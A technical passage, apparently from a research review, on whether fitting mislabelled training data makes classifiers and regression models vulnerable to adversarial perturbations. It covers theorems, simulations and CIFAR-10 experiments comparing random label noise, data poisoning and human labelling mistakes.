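Another theorem, by Sanyal and colleagues, shows how the choice of model determines whether the model fits wrong labels. The inputs are numbers between 0 and $2^n$, each within 1/4 of a whole number from a fairly small set. An input's true label depends on a hidden subset of the binary digits of the nearest whole number. The label is 1 if an odd number of those digits are 1s, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the hidden subset is the first and third digits from the right. An input of 4.1 rounds to 4, or 100 in binary, so its label is 1. An input of 5.2 rounds to 5, or 101, so its label is 0.

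Suppose the training example at 5.2 has the wrong label. A learner that considers only these parity rules cannot fit it, because every such rule gives 5.2 the same label as 4.9 and every other number that rounds to 5. The learner can take a majority vote near each whole number, which removes the noise, and then solve linear equations to find the hidden digits. With enough data, the parity rule that makes the fewest training errors has zero test error, and zero adversarial error for any budget below 1/4.

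A learner that uses unions of intervals can fit the wrong label at 5.2 by treating that point as its own interval. It can fit every training label this way without raising its test error. However, when the budget is small and the number of training examples is on the order of $n/(\eta\rho^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors, every union of intervals that fits the noisy labels has an adversarial error of at least 10%.

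Sanyal and colleagues suggest that networks are more like the unions of intervals than the parity rule. A union of intervals remains one when the whole pattern shifts sideways, whereas a parity rule depends on exact positions. Convolutional networks have a similar invariance to position built in, and Sanyal and colleagues suspect that too many such invariances may reduce robustness. They did not test this idea on networks.

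The theorem helps explain why some models avoid the problem, but not why wrong labels hurt networks more than it predicts. The unions of intervals are vulnerable only because the inputs lie on a line, where every input soon has a mislabelled example nearby as the number of such examples grows. In thousands of dimensions, a model whose decision boundary curved just as tightly around single examples could be robust, like the classifier on the sphere.

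### A conjecture about small networks

Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, the exponential sample size is unnecessary. Let the hidden layer have $k$ neurons. They propose that for some distribution of inputs in $[0,1]^d$, any such network that fits the noisy labels has an adversarial error above a fixed constant once

$$m \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\mathrm{poly}(k,d)}{\eta},$$

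where $\mathrm{poly}(k,d)$ is some polynomial in $k$ and $d$, and the bound ignores logarithmic factors. This would exclude the classifier on the sphere, since a network of moderate size cannot store an exponential number of exceptions.

The choice of polynomial matters. A network with $k$ neurons has about $kd$ weights, and for the usual activation functions a standard counting argument shows that it cannot fit random label flips in many more than $kd/\eta$ examples. For larger training sets, the conjecture is vacuously true because no such network fits the data. To explain the experiments, a proof would have to cover smaller training sets, which real networks do fit.

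It would also need to separate the harm done by wrong labels from vulnerability that would exist without them. Frei and colleagues proved that gradient descent can produce highly vulnerable two-layer networks from clean data, and the conjecture does not require noisy labels to make a network more vulnerable than clean labels would. The closest existing result that Paleka and Sanyal mention, by Elvis Dohmatob in 2021, covers a large class of networks, but in a setting where even the best possible classifier makes errors.

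### What trained networks do around a wrong label

If inductive bias spreads the errors, the effect should be visible in the predictions around mislabelled training images. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, with either clean labels or 20% label noise. They took three training images at a time, sampled 2,500 points on the plane through them, and recorded the predicted class at each point.

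With noisy labels, networks just wide enough to fit the training data split these planes into many small, irregular regions, and the mislabelled images lay right next to a boundary. In networks of the standard width, about six times wider, the boundaries were smooth and the mislabelled images lay in the middle of their own wrongly classified regions. As the networks became wider, the distance from a mislabelled image to the edge of its region, measured in random directions, grew and test error fell. This fall in test error as networks grow past the size needed to fit the data is part of a pattern called double descent. Somepalli and colleagues concluded that the high test error of the smaller networks came mostly from unnecessary fragmentation, not from the regions needed to fit the wrong labels.

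*Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) repeated the count of regions and extended it to the hidden layers. Fragmentation decreased gradually with depth, so later layers divided their inputs more simply than earlier layers did.

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) measured the regions differently, by removing fine detail from each training image in several small steps and checking whether the network still predicted the training label. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, large convolutional networks confidently predicted the wrong label over a large volume around each mislabelled image. The loss was almost flat there, as it was around correctly labelled images. A ResNet trained with more standard methods behaved similarly.

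Both sets of measurements suggest that large networks predict a wrong label across a wide region around the mislabelled image, rather than in a narrow spike between correct predictions. In Belkin and colleagues' weighted vote, by contrast, these regions shrink quickly as data accumulates. The measurements also complicate the law of robustness. A larger network can be smoother around its training data, as the law suggests, but around a mislabelled image this smoothness extends the wrong prediction to nearby images.

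These results do not yet explain the adversarial errors, because an attacker doesn't move in random directions. In 3,072 dimensions, if an image is at a distance $r$ from a flat boundary, a straight line from the image in a random direction, if it crosses the boundary at all, usually travels more than $50r$ to reach it. The region around a mislabelled image could therefore look large in random directions and still have an edge very close to the image. Gamba and colleagues similarly note that their method measures average behaviour and is unlikely to find adversarial directions. A large region around a mislabelled training image also doesn't show that ordinary test images are close to it.

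The explanation may lie in the network's internal representation. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) examined the nearest neighbours of mislabelled training examples in the features that networks had learned. For small networks trained on 4,000 MNIST digits with 10% or 20% label noise, most of the neighbours belonged to the example's true class about 70% of the time. So a 3 labelled as an 8 usually stays among the other 3s, and the network has to separate it from them by some small difference. An attacker who can produce that difference in an ordinary 3 might get it classified as an 8 too. This would fit Sanyal and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples bunch around mislabelled digits, although neither experiment tested the mechanism directly.

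Wrong labels might also make a network vulnerable without creating a region of error around each example. To memorize an arbitrary label, a network has to use details that distinguish one picture from all the others, and these may be the fine, fragile patterns that attackers exploit. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports some evidence for this from networks trained on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, with 20% to 100% of the labels randomized. Networks trained at lower noise levels relied more on coarse patterns, which are harder to disturb, but those trained at higher levels used coarse and fine patterns about equally. If this is the main mechanism, wrong labels would make a network more fragile on all images, including those that look nothing like the mislabelled ones.

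### Telling the explanations apart

Retraining could distinguish these two mechanisms. Researchers could flip 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, train a set of networks, and record which test images an attacker can exploit with a very small perturbation. They could then correct the flipped labels in half of the dataset and train again, choosing the half so that some test images have all their nearest mislabelled neighbours corrected and others have none. If each wrong label creates its own region of error, the first group should become much more robust than the second. If wrong labels push the network towards fragile features in general, both groups should improve by about the same amount. Researchers should measure "nearest" in both pixels and learned features, since the toy-MNIST results suggest that the two measures can disagree completely.

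Another test would be to vary the size of the dataset. A training set of 50,000 images with 5% label noise has as many wrong labels as one of 25,000 images with 10%. In the T model, vulnerability depends on the number of wrong labels, so the noise should increase vulnerability by about the same amount in both cases, compared with networks trained on the same images with clean labels. If networks learn fragile features because of the share of wrong labels, the increase should be larger for the smaller dataset.

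## Can a model fit noise and be both accurate and robust?

Inductive bias is hard to study in deep networks, but in linear models its effect on robustness can be worked out exactly. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, start from a simple formula. If a linear model with weights $\hat\theta$ makes an error of size $|e|$ at some input, the best attack within a budget $\rho$ raises it to

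$$|e| + \rho\,\|\hat\theta\|_*.$$

For ℓ2 attacks, $\|\hat\theta\|_*$ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, and for ℓ∞ attacks it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. A model can therefore be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still be vulnerable to attack because its weights are large.

### Memorizing 100 labels in 10,000 dimensions

Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates. The first is 10 for one class and −10 for the other. The rest are random, with variance 1, and independent of the class. A classifier that gives the first coordinate a weight of 0.1 and ignores the others outputs 1 or −1 and is always right. To change its answer, an attacker has to move the first coordinate by 10, whether the change is measured in the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm.

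If 100 of 1,000 training labels are flipped, the classifier has to shift its output at each flipped example by 2, for instance from 1 to −1, to fit the new label. It can add a small multiple of the example's random coordinates to its weights. Those coordinates form a vector of length about 100, so an addition of length 0.02 is enough. The 100 additions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so their sum has a length of about 0.02 × √100, or 0.2.

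On a new input, these extra weights add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, so outputs are about 1 ± 0.2 for one class and −1 ± 0.2 for the other. A mistake requires a deviation five times that size, which happens less than once in three million inputs, so the classifier is almost perfectly accurate even though it fits all the wrong labels.

But it is much less robust. The whole weight vector now has length 0.22, so an ℓ2 change of about 4.5 is enough to flip a typical output, down from 10. The absolute values of the weights add up to about 16, so an ℓ∞ change of about 0.06 is enough to do the same, also down from 10. The adversarial error is about 16% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and over 99% with a budget of 0.1.

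The ℓ∞ attack moves the input slightly along all 100 memorized directions at once, without needing to come close to any mislabelled example. Mislabelled examples are typically about 141 away from a new input, while the attack moves the input a total distance of only about 6.

Choosing better weights would improve robustness only to a limited extent. Adding up the conditions for fitting the 100 wrong labels shows that any linear classifier that fits them must give the random coordinates at least as much weight as the first coordinate in the ℓ2 norm, and about 25 times as much in the ℓ1 norm. An ℓ2 change of 7.1 or an ℓ∞ change of 0.4 is therefore enough to change the prediction for half of all inputs.

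More dimensions help against ℓ2 attacks but not against ℓ∞ attacks. With a million coordinates instead of 10,000, the ℓ2 change needed recovers to 9.8, but the ℓ∞ change stays at 0.06, because there are a hundred times as many weights and each is a hundredth of the size. Ribeiro and Schön found the same difference in simulations of the shortest weight vector that fits the data. In one simulation, adding features steadily improved test error and robustness to ℓ2 attacks but steadily reduced robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. They proved that the ℓ2 norm shrinks, but their claim about the ℓ1 norm was a conjecture backed by experiments.

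### When benign overfitting makes the weights explode

The size of the random coordinates also affects ℓ2 robustness. If their standard deviation were 0.01 instead of 1, the classifier would need memorizing weights 100 times as large to fit the same wrong labels. Outputs on new inputs would still be 1 ± 0.2, because the random coordinates of those inputs would be 100 times smaller, but an ℓ2 change of only 0.05 would flip a typical output. ℓ2 robustness therefore depends on the total variance along the spare directions, while accuracy depends on how many of them there are.

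Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, turned this into a theorem about ridgeless regression, the shortest exact fit that Bartlett and colleagues studied. Let $V$ be the total variance of the inputs along the weak directions, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the training values. The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The inputs vary independently along each direction, without heavy tails.
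2. The true value is linear in the input, with a weight vector $\theta$ of finite length. The signs of its entries are random.
3. Overfitting is benign. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the strong directions become few compared with $n$, the weak ones become many, and the model loses a vanishing part of the signal.
4. The noise is not too small: $n\sigma^2/V$ goes to infinity.

Then, for any fixed ℓ2 budget $\rho$ above zero,

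$$R_{\mathrm{std}}(\hat\theta) \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{R_{\mathrm{adv},\rho}(\hat\theta)}{\rho^2} \to \infty.$$

Accuracy and robustness are both measured by the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the true value, without an attack for accuracy and with one for robustness. The true model is robust because an attacker can change its output by at most $\rho\|\theta\|$.

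To prove this, Hao and Zhang show that the adversarial error is at least $\rho^2$ times the average squared length of the fitted weights. That average is at least of order $n\sigma^2/V$. Roughly, the model needs weights of length $\sigma/\sqrt V$ to fit one noise value, and the $n$ contributions are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths roughly add. In the earlier example with 100 training values and 10,000 weak directions, $V$ is 1 and the weights have a length of about $10\sigma$. A small $V$ helps accuracy because the weak directions absorb little of the signal, but it also makes the weights longer.

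This damage comes from the noise. When the training values contain no noise, the shortest fit is a projection of $\theta$ onto the directions that the training inputs span, so it is never longer than $\theta$. Donhauser and colleagues found that such a fit can still be less robust than a penalized one.

Hao and Zhang also asked whether a ridge penalty would solve the problem. Under further conditions, mainly that the variances and the true weights fall off slowly from one direction to the next, they proved that for every penalty $\lambda > 0$

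$$\frac{R_{\mathrm{std}}(\hat\theta_\lambda)}{\|\theta\|^2\,R_{\mathrm{std}}(\hat\theta_0)} + \frac{R_{\mathrm{adv},\rho}(\hat\theta_\lambda)}{\rho^2} \to \infty.$$

A penalty strong enough to keep the adversarial error bounded therefore makes the ordinary error many times larger than it would be without a penalty. But the ordinary error without a penalty is itself going to zero, so the penalized model's ordinary error may also go to zero, only more slowly. This result is weaker than the trade-off they describe, in which the two errors cannot both be small. If the variances or the true weights fall off quickly, a model can keep only the first few directions and be both accurate and robust.

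The explosion can also be very slow. In one of Hao and Zhang's examples, the lower bound on the squared length of the weights is proportional to $n^{1/4}/\log n$, which is about 1.1 for 10,000 training points and 2.3 for a million. The same example requires $e^{n^{3/4}}$ input dimensions, which is $e^{1000}$ for 10,000 training points.

They extended the result to two-layer ReLU networks so wide that their weights barely move during training, which makes them behave almost like linear models. Their example network has $n^2$ input dimensions and $e^n$ neurons, so it is very different from any real network.

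### A cost for every model that fits the noise

Hao and Zhang's theorem applies to one particular way of fitting the data, and another interpolating model might do better. Peng and Yang therefore looked for a limit that applies to all of them. Their inputs fill the cube $[0,1]^d$ without large gaps or concentrations. The true function has smoothness $\beta$, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. They call a model $f$ a δ-interpolator if it comes within $\delta$ of every training value:

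$$\max_{1\le i\le n} |f(x_i) - y_i| \le \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0$ the fit is exact. Peng and Yang then compare the best possible δ-interpolator with the best possible model of any kind, both judged on the true function that is hardest for them. The benchmark for models of any kind comes from their earlier paper, *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025). Up to constant factors, the lowest achievable adversarial error is

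$$\rho^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The first term reflects how much the true function can change within the budget. The second is the usual error from learning from $n$ noisy examples. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024) gives a bound with the same two parts for the error at the worst input instead of the average error.

For δ-interpolators, Peng and Yang proved that the lowest achievable error is

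$$\rho^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} + \int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,x_i\in B_\rho(x)} (|\xi_i|-\delta)_+^2\,dx,$$

where $(t)_+$ means $t$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last term is the cost of interpolation given earlier for an exact fit, with each noise value $\xi_i$ now reduced by the tolerance $\delta$. Its size depends on $\delta$ and on $n\rho^d$, roughly the number of training examples within reach:

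| Tolerance δ | Extra adversarial error |
|---|---|
| At least a certain multiple of √(log n) | No larger than the usual cost of learning |
| Above a constant, but growing more slowly than √(log n) | At least min(nρ^d, 1), times a factor that shrinks more slowly than any power of n |
| At most a constant multiple of the noise's standard deviation, including an exact fit | About nρ^d when that is small, at least a constant once it reaches about 1, and about log(nρ^d) once it is above a multiple of log n |

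The threshold is $\sqrt{\log n}$ because the largest of $n$ Gaussian noise values is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. For a million examples that is about $5.3\sigma$. A model with a looser tolerance than this can ignore the noise completely, so it hardly counts as an interpolator.

Fitting the training data exactly makes a model vulnerable to much smaller attacks. With one input dimension, smoothness 1 and $n = 1{,}000$ training examples, a model that doesn't have to fit the data exactly keeps its ordinary accuracy against attacks of up to about $n^{-1/3}$, or 0.1, ignoring constants. A model that fits the data exactly keeps it only up to about $n^{-5/3}$, or 0.00001.

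The curse of sample size grows slowly because the largest squared noise value does too. It is typically about 3.4 times the noise variance among ten examples and only about 11.5 times among 1,000. Without interpolation, extra data never makes the achievable error worse. Ribeiro and Schön's formulas show a similar effect of sample size in linear models that fit the noise. If every input has a length of about 1 and there are far more features than examples, fitting the noise adds about $n\sigma^2$ to the squared length of the weights, so each new example makes the model a little more sensitive.

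Peng and Yang constructed smooth interpolators that follow a good estimate of the true function except very close to the training inputs. These have the same extra adversarial error, up to constant factors, so sudden jumps in the fitted function do not explain it either. A better network architecture therefore cannot remove the extra error as long as the network still fits the noise that closely.

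### Where the damage comes from in simulations

Peng and Yang's simulations, some of which came up earlier, compared six methods on 80 noisy examples of the function $x^3 - x$, with inputs between −2 and 2 and a noise variance of 0.5. The median squared errors over 100 repetitions were:

| Method | No attack | Attack of up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
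| Same curve, moved to within about 0.9 of every training value | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same curve, moved to within 0.3 of every training value | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Weighted average with unlimited weight on the nearest point, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour, exact fit | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer ReLU network with the smallest weights that fit exactly | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The weighted average is the clearest case of overfitting that is benign only without an attack. Its ordinary error was close to that of the smooth curve, but its error under attack was about five times as high. An attack harmed the nearest neighbour rule less because it was already inaccurate, having spread each noise value over a wide range of inputs. The network had the highest error with and without an attack, although its results varied widely between repetitions.

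The theory accounts for these numbers well. The 80 inputs cover an interval of length 4, so an attacker who can move an input by 0.05 in either direction has two training examples within reach on average. The larger of two squared noise values averages 0.82, and the weighted average's error was 0.827. In the simulation where more data made things worse, the attacker's budget was 0.1, and going from 80 examples to 300 raised the average number within reach from 4 to 15. The largest squared noise value averages about 1.2 among 4 examples and 2.2 among 15, and the measured errors were 1.233 and 2.246. This calculation is rough because it treats the number of examples within reach as fixed and ignores other sources of error, but it suggests that nearly all of the damage comes from the single noisiest training example the attacker can reach.

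The growing adversarial error of their fuel-economy network is harder to explain this way. With two inputs, adversarial error was lowest after about 20 passes over the data and ordinary error after about 30, so getting a robust network would have required stopping training earlier. If the 300 training cars were spread evenly over the possible inputs, an attack with a budget of 0.1 could reach about 12 of them from a given starting point.

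With seven inputs, the same calculation gives 0.004 cars within reach, so the theory would predict almost no increase in adversarial error, yet the error still grew. Real cars are not spread evenly, since heavy ones tend to have more horsepower, so more of them may be within reach than calculated. The network may also have made errors well away from the training examples, as image networks seem to do.

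### Whether the limit applies to images

Peng and Yang conclude that networks that interpolate noisy data cannot be robust, whatever their architecture. This holds if the number of input dimensions stays fixed as the dataset grows. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* also studies fixed dimensions, on the grounds that this is often more realistic. For images, however, the limit depends heavily on what counts as a dimension.

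With the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, an attacker can choose each pixel value from a window that covers about 6% of its range. If images were spread evenly over all possible pixel values, the expected number of training images within reach would be

$$50{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{16}{255}\right)^{3072} \approx 10^{-3689}.$$

This is zero for any practical purpose, so the extra term would vanish and an interpolating network could be as robust as any other.

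Images do not fill the space evenly, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller. If CIFAR-10 images varied evenly in $k$ directions and the budget covered the same share of each, an attacker would have at least one training image within reach only if $k$ were below about 4, which is very few for photographs of animals and vehicles. For MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the limit is about 21 directions, which is within Bubeck and Sellke's guess of 15 to 150. With 15 directions, an attacker would have about 28 training digits within reach, and with 150 essentially none. So the theorem might apply to handwritten digits at large budgets, but it probably has very little relevance to photographs.

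Peng and Yang's theorem covers every interpolating model, but the added vulnerability it proves comes only from attacks that reach a training example. Hao and Zhang's theorem includes attacks that stay far from any training example, but it applies only to the minimum-norm linear fit and close variants. A proof that fitting noise must cause vulnerability on photographs would have to cover attacks far from training examples, for the models that training actually produces.

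### Networks that fit wrong labels and resist attacks

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) also gives a positive result, this time for two-layer networks. The noisy data are nearly the same as those Chen and colleagues used for linear classifiers, with clusters centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The paper proves that adversarial training can drive the loss on attacked training examples close to zero, even for the mislabelled ones. If the attack budget is small enough, the adversarial error on test data is then close to the label noise rate, which is again about the best possible with noisy test labels.

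Wang and colleagues also called the earlier claim of benign overfitting in the linear case questionable, because Chen and colleagues had shown that their classifier fits the training labels and resists attacks on new inputs, but not that it resists attacks on the training examples. This objection matters if the goal is a low adversarial training loss, which adversarial training is supposed to achieve. It does not affect the narrower question of whether a classifier can fit wrong labels and be robust on new inputs.

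Resisting attacks on a mislabelled training example has a cost of its own. The network must give the wrong label not just at the example but everywhere within the budget $\rho$ around it. An attacker can then exploit any new input within $2\rho$ of the example, twice the usual reach. On the data Wang and colleagues study this does no harm, because the inputs are so far apart. The number of dimensions must be at least a constant multiple of

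$$\max\{\,n\|\mu\|^2,\; n^2(\log(n/\delta)+\rho^2)\,\},$$

where $\delta$ is now the allowed probability of failure. They suggest medical data as a realistic case, since a study may have few patients and a great many measurements of each. For 100 patients and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires at least 76,000 measurements per patient, even if the unknown constant is only 1.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, reached a similar conclusion for a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind most current AI models. Each image in their model consists of several patches. One patch contains a fixed pattern $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$ that determines the class, and the others contain random noise. The attacker can change every patch by up to $\rho$ in the ℓ2 norm. If the pattern is strong enough relative to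 the noise, adversarial training leads to an adversarial error of at most

$$\exp\left(-C\,\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sigma_p^2}\left(1-\frac{\rho}{\|\mu\|}\right)^2\right),$$

where $\|\mu\|$ is the length of either pattern, $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of the noise along each direction and $C$ is a constant.

When the perturbation budget is well below $\|\mu\|$, the network learns which patch to attend to, much as it would without attacks. At moderate budgets, the perturbations cancel this learning, so the network gives every patch about equal weight and acts like a linear model. Larger budgets lead to substantial errors.

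But this model contains no wrong labels. The network can memorize the random patches instead, so the result shows that a transformer can overfit irrelevant detail and remain robust. It does not establish whether a transformer would also remain robust after fitting mislabelled images.

### Norm, budget, noise and training

Hao and Zhang attribute the difference between their result and Chen and colleagues' to the low label noise in Chen and colleagues' setting. Their own condition compares the noise with $V/n$, which suggests that the large variance of the inputs also matters, because it keeps the memorizing weights short. In Chen and colleagues' data, the total variance $V$ of the random variation is of order $d$, the number of dimensions, and $d$ must be at least of order $n^2$. The ratio $V/n$ is then at least of order $n$, so even a sizeable noise rate would be small by comparison.

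In regression, that much random variation would usually make the predictions far too small, because the weak directions would absorb most of the signal. A classifier can tolerate this because only the sign of its output matters. This is partly why the positive theorems are about classification and Hao and Zhang's negative theorem is about regression.

The choice of norm can reverse the conclusion on the same data. Against ℓ2 attacks, Chen and colleagues' classifier can withstand a fixed budget as the number of dimensions grows. Against ℓ∞ attacks, their theorem guarantees robustness only up to a budget of about $\|\mu\|/d$ per coordinate. In the earlier example with 40,000 dimensions and $\|\mu\| = 20$, this is 0.0005, ignoring constants. The guarantee is pessimistic, since the one-step classifier in that example still classified more than half of inputs correctly at a budget of 0.06. But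 image benchmarks often use ℓ∞ budgets, for which the positive theorems give the weakest guarantees.

Adversarial training does not always stop a model from fitting noise. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proved that if there are more parameters than examples, adversarial training with a small enough budget returns exactly the shortest interpolating solution. Against ℓ2 attacks, this is the same solution whose adversarial error can become very large. In the example with 100 training values and 10,000 weak directions, training with any budget up to about 0.04 would make no difference, assuming the signal and the noise are of similar size. Above the threshold, the model stops fitting the noise exactly and behaves more like one trained with a penalty on large weights.

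Which weight vector counts as shortest depends on the attack used in training. Training against ℓ∞ attacks minimizes the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to concentrate them on a few coordinates. A model with the smallest ℓ2 norm can remain vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks, and Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on the damage grows with the square root of the number of features. In the example with 100 flipped labels, a classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks could therefore be more robust than the one described. It would still have to fit the wrong labels, so at least half of all inputs would be within about 0.4 of a point where the output changes, compared with 10 for a classifier that ignored the wrong labels.

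None of these theorems covers CIFAR-10. It has far too few dimensions for the positive results on noisy labels, and its images are too far apart for Peng and Yang's limit to apply, unless they vary in only a few directions. A fairly direct test would train one network on clean labels and another on the same images with some labels flipped, then compare how steeply their outputs change around ordinary test images. In the linear example, fitting the wrong labels makes the output about twice as steep in the ℓ2 norm and 160 times as steep in the ℓ∞ norm. A similar gap between the two networks would suggest that memorizing noise makes networks fragile in the same way.

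## Are human labelling errors as harmful as random flips, and how much do they explain?

Most experiments that link wrong labels to adversarial vulnerability use labels flipped at random. The wrong labels in ordinary datasets come from people, who find some pictures harder than others and tend to confuse classes that look alike. The share of vulnerability on a benchmark that these mistakes explain depends on how many there are and how much harm each one does.

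### Random flips and the worst possible flips

The worst kind of label noise is data poisoning, where an attacker chooses which training examples get wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal compared it with uniform noise. In their theorem, the attacker adds $N$ mislabelled examples anywhere real inputs can occur. Under uniform noise, each of $T$ random training examples is mislabelled with probability $\eta$.

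Let $V_\rho$ be the probability that a random input has a mislabelled training example within distance $\rho$. If perturbations never change the true class, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of at least $V_\rho$. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V^{\text{uniform}}_{2\rho} \;\geq\; \tfrac12\,V^{\text{poison}}_{\rho} \qquad\text{if}\qquad T \;\geq\; \frac{2N}{\eta\,V^{\text{poison}}_{\rho}}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta}.$$

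Uniform label noise does at least half as much damage as the best poisoner if the perturbation budget doubles and the training set is large enough.

The proof follows that of the covering theorem, with the poisoner's examples as the centres of $N$ balls of radius $\rho$. Ignoring the nearly empty balls again excludes at most half of the vulnerable inputs. Random noise eventually puts a mislabelled example in every remaining ball, but rarely at the centre, so an attacker may need to move an input by up to $2\rho$ to reach it.

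Paleka and Sanyal conclude that uniform noise is almost as harmful as poisoning, but the two concessions are substantial. Suppose a poisoner adds 500 wrong labels to a dataset of 50,000, a noise rate of 1%, and makes half of all inputs vulnerable. With uniform noise at the same rate, the formula requires about 1.84 million training examples for 95% confidence. This is 37 times as much data, with about 18,400 wrong labels instead of 500.

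Doubling the budget also matters a great deal in high dimensions. If inputs fill a ball of radius $\rho$ evenly and the budget is $\rho$, one wrong label at the centre makes all of them vulnerable. But two random points in the ball are typically about $1.4\rho$ apart in the ℓ2 norm, so a wrong label at a random position is too far away to affect nearly any input until the budget grows, and a budget of $2\rho$ is enough to cover that distance.

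With real networks, a few well-chosen label flips can harm the prediction on a particular image far more than random flips. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, mislabelling 35 training examples chosen for that image is enough to change the prediction without altering the image itself, according to *Datamodels* (2022). Harming predictions on many images at once is harder. Paleka and Sanyal cite work by Lu and colleagues (2022) in which poisoning reduced networks' overall test accuracy by about as much as uniform noise did on some datasets.

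### Noise confined to rare groups

Some label noise is much less harmful than uniform noise. To prove this, Paleka and Sanyal used inputs that lie on a line in intervals of length 1/2, separated by gaps of 1/2. Half of all inputs fall in $A$ common intervals, and the other half are spread over $B$ rare ones, where $B$ is much larger than $A$. All inputs have the same true class. One dataset has uniform noise at rate $\eta$. The other has noise at rate $2\eta$ in the rare intervals and none in the common ones, so both have the same number of wrong labels on average.

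For example, there might be 10 common groups, 10,000 rare groups and 2,000 training examples. With 5% noise, each dataset has about 100 wrong labels. A budget just under 1/2 lets an attacker move an input anywhere within its own group but not into another group.

Uniform noise puts about 50 of the wrong labels in the common groups, or five in each. Nearly every common input is then vulnerable, so the adversarial error is about 50%. If all 100 wrong labels are in rare groups, they affect at most about 100 of the 10,000 rare groups. That is 1% of the rare inputs and 0.5% of all inputs, so the same number of wrong labels causes about a hundredth of the adversarial error.

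In general, when the number of training examples is roughly proportional to $A$, uniform noise gives every interpolating classifier an adversarial error above some constant. With the confined noise, at least one interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of only order $A/B$.

That classifier is wrong only at the mislabelled examples, so the result does not guarantee that a trained network would do as well. The protection also disappears as the dataset grows. With 200,000 training examples, the rare groups in this example would contain about 10,000 wrong labels, an average of one per group, and about 32% of all inputs would be vulnerable.

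The example is relevant to real data because many image datasets have a long tail of unusual pictures, which people are most likely to mislabel.

### Mistakes that people made

Paleka and Sanyal tested human labelling errors directly, using labels that Wei and colleagues (2022) had collected by asking people to relabel CIFAR images. For CIFAR-10, three people labelled each image, and about 9% of the majority labels were wrong. For CIFAR-100, about 40% of the labels were wrong.

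They trained a ResNet34, a 34-layer network, on each dataset until it fitted every label. They repeated this with uniform noise at the same rates and with the original labels, then attacked all the networks using PGD with a range of ℓ∞ budgets.

On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained on the human labels had lower adversarial error than those trained on labels with uniform noise. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. Paleka and Sanyal do not make this claim for CIFAR-100, where the noise rate was more than four times as high.

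The human mistakes were harmless even though the ResNet34 fitted all of them. More recent networks also fit nearly all such mistakes. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision transformer and a modern convolutional network on several versions of the human CIFAR labels. By the end of training, the networks predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels.

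Li and colleagues note, however, that training methods designed for noisy labels work less well on human mistakes than on artificial ones at the same rate. A kind of noise can therefore harm learning without making networks much more vulnerable to attack.

### Why human mistakes may do less harm

One explanation is that people mislabel unusual pictures, as in the example with rare groups. For each CIFAR-10 class, Paleka and Sanyal compared the average memorization score of images that people had mislabelled with the class average. The mislabelled images scored higher, which suggests that they are less typical. However, a wrong label by itself raises an image's score, so the comparison supports this explanation only if the scores come from networks trained on the original labels.

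An experiment with adversarial training also suggests that the effect of wrong labels depends on which images have them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, gave random labels to 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Accuracy under attack barely changed when these were the images hardest for networks to learn, but fell steadily during training when they were the easiest. However, the two groups also differ in how useful their correct labels are. Corrupting the easy images removes 5,000 good examples as well as adding noise, whereas a network loses little from corrupting the hard ones if it learned little from them to begin with.

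Another explanation is that people choose plausible wrong labels. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 categories of five, such as trees. Li and colleagues found that 35% of the human mistakes named another class in the correct category, compared with the 4% that random choice would produce. A network has to change less to fit one oak mislabelled as a maple than to fit one mislabelled as a bus.

People also make the same mistakes repeatedly, so networks can learn them as rules. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) found that on test images whose listed labels were wrong, larger networks predicted the listed label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. The networks had not trained on these images, so they must have learned similar mistakes from the training set.

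If people regularly confuse two kinds of snake, a network can fit the wrong labels by confusing the same two kinds, without finding a tiny detail that separates each mislabelled picture from all the others. Such a network makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures, but it may have fewer isolated pockets of error for an attacker to exploit.

A further experiment could separate these explanations using two versions of CIFAR-10. The first would have wrong labels on randomly chosen images, with the same confusions between classes that people make. The second would have wrong labels on the images that people actually mislabelled, but with the new classes chosen at random. If only the first version did little harm, the explanation would be the choice of wrong label, whereas little harm from only the second would point to the choice of image.

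### How many labels are wrong

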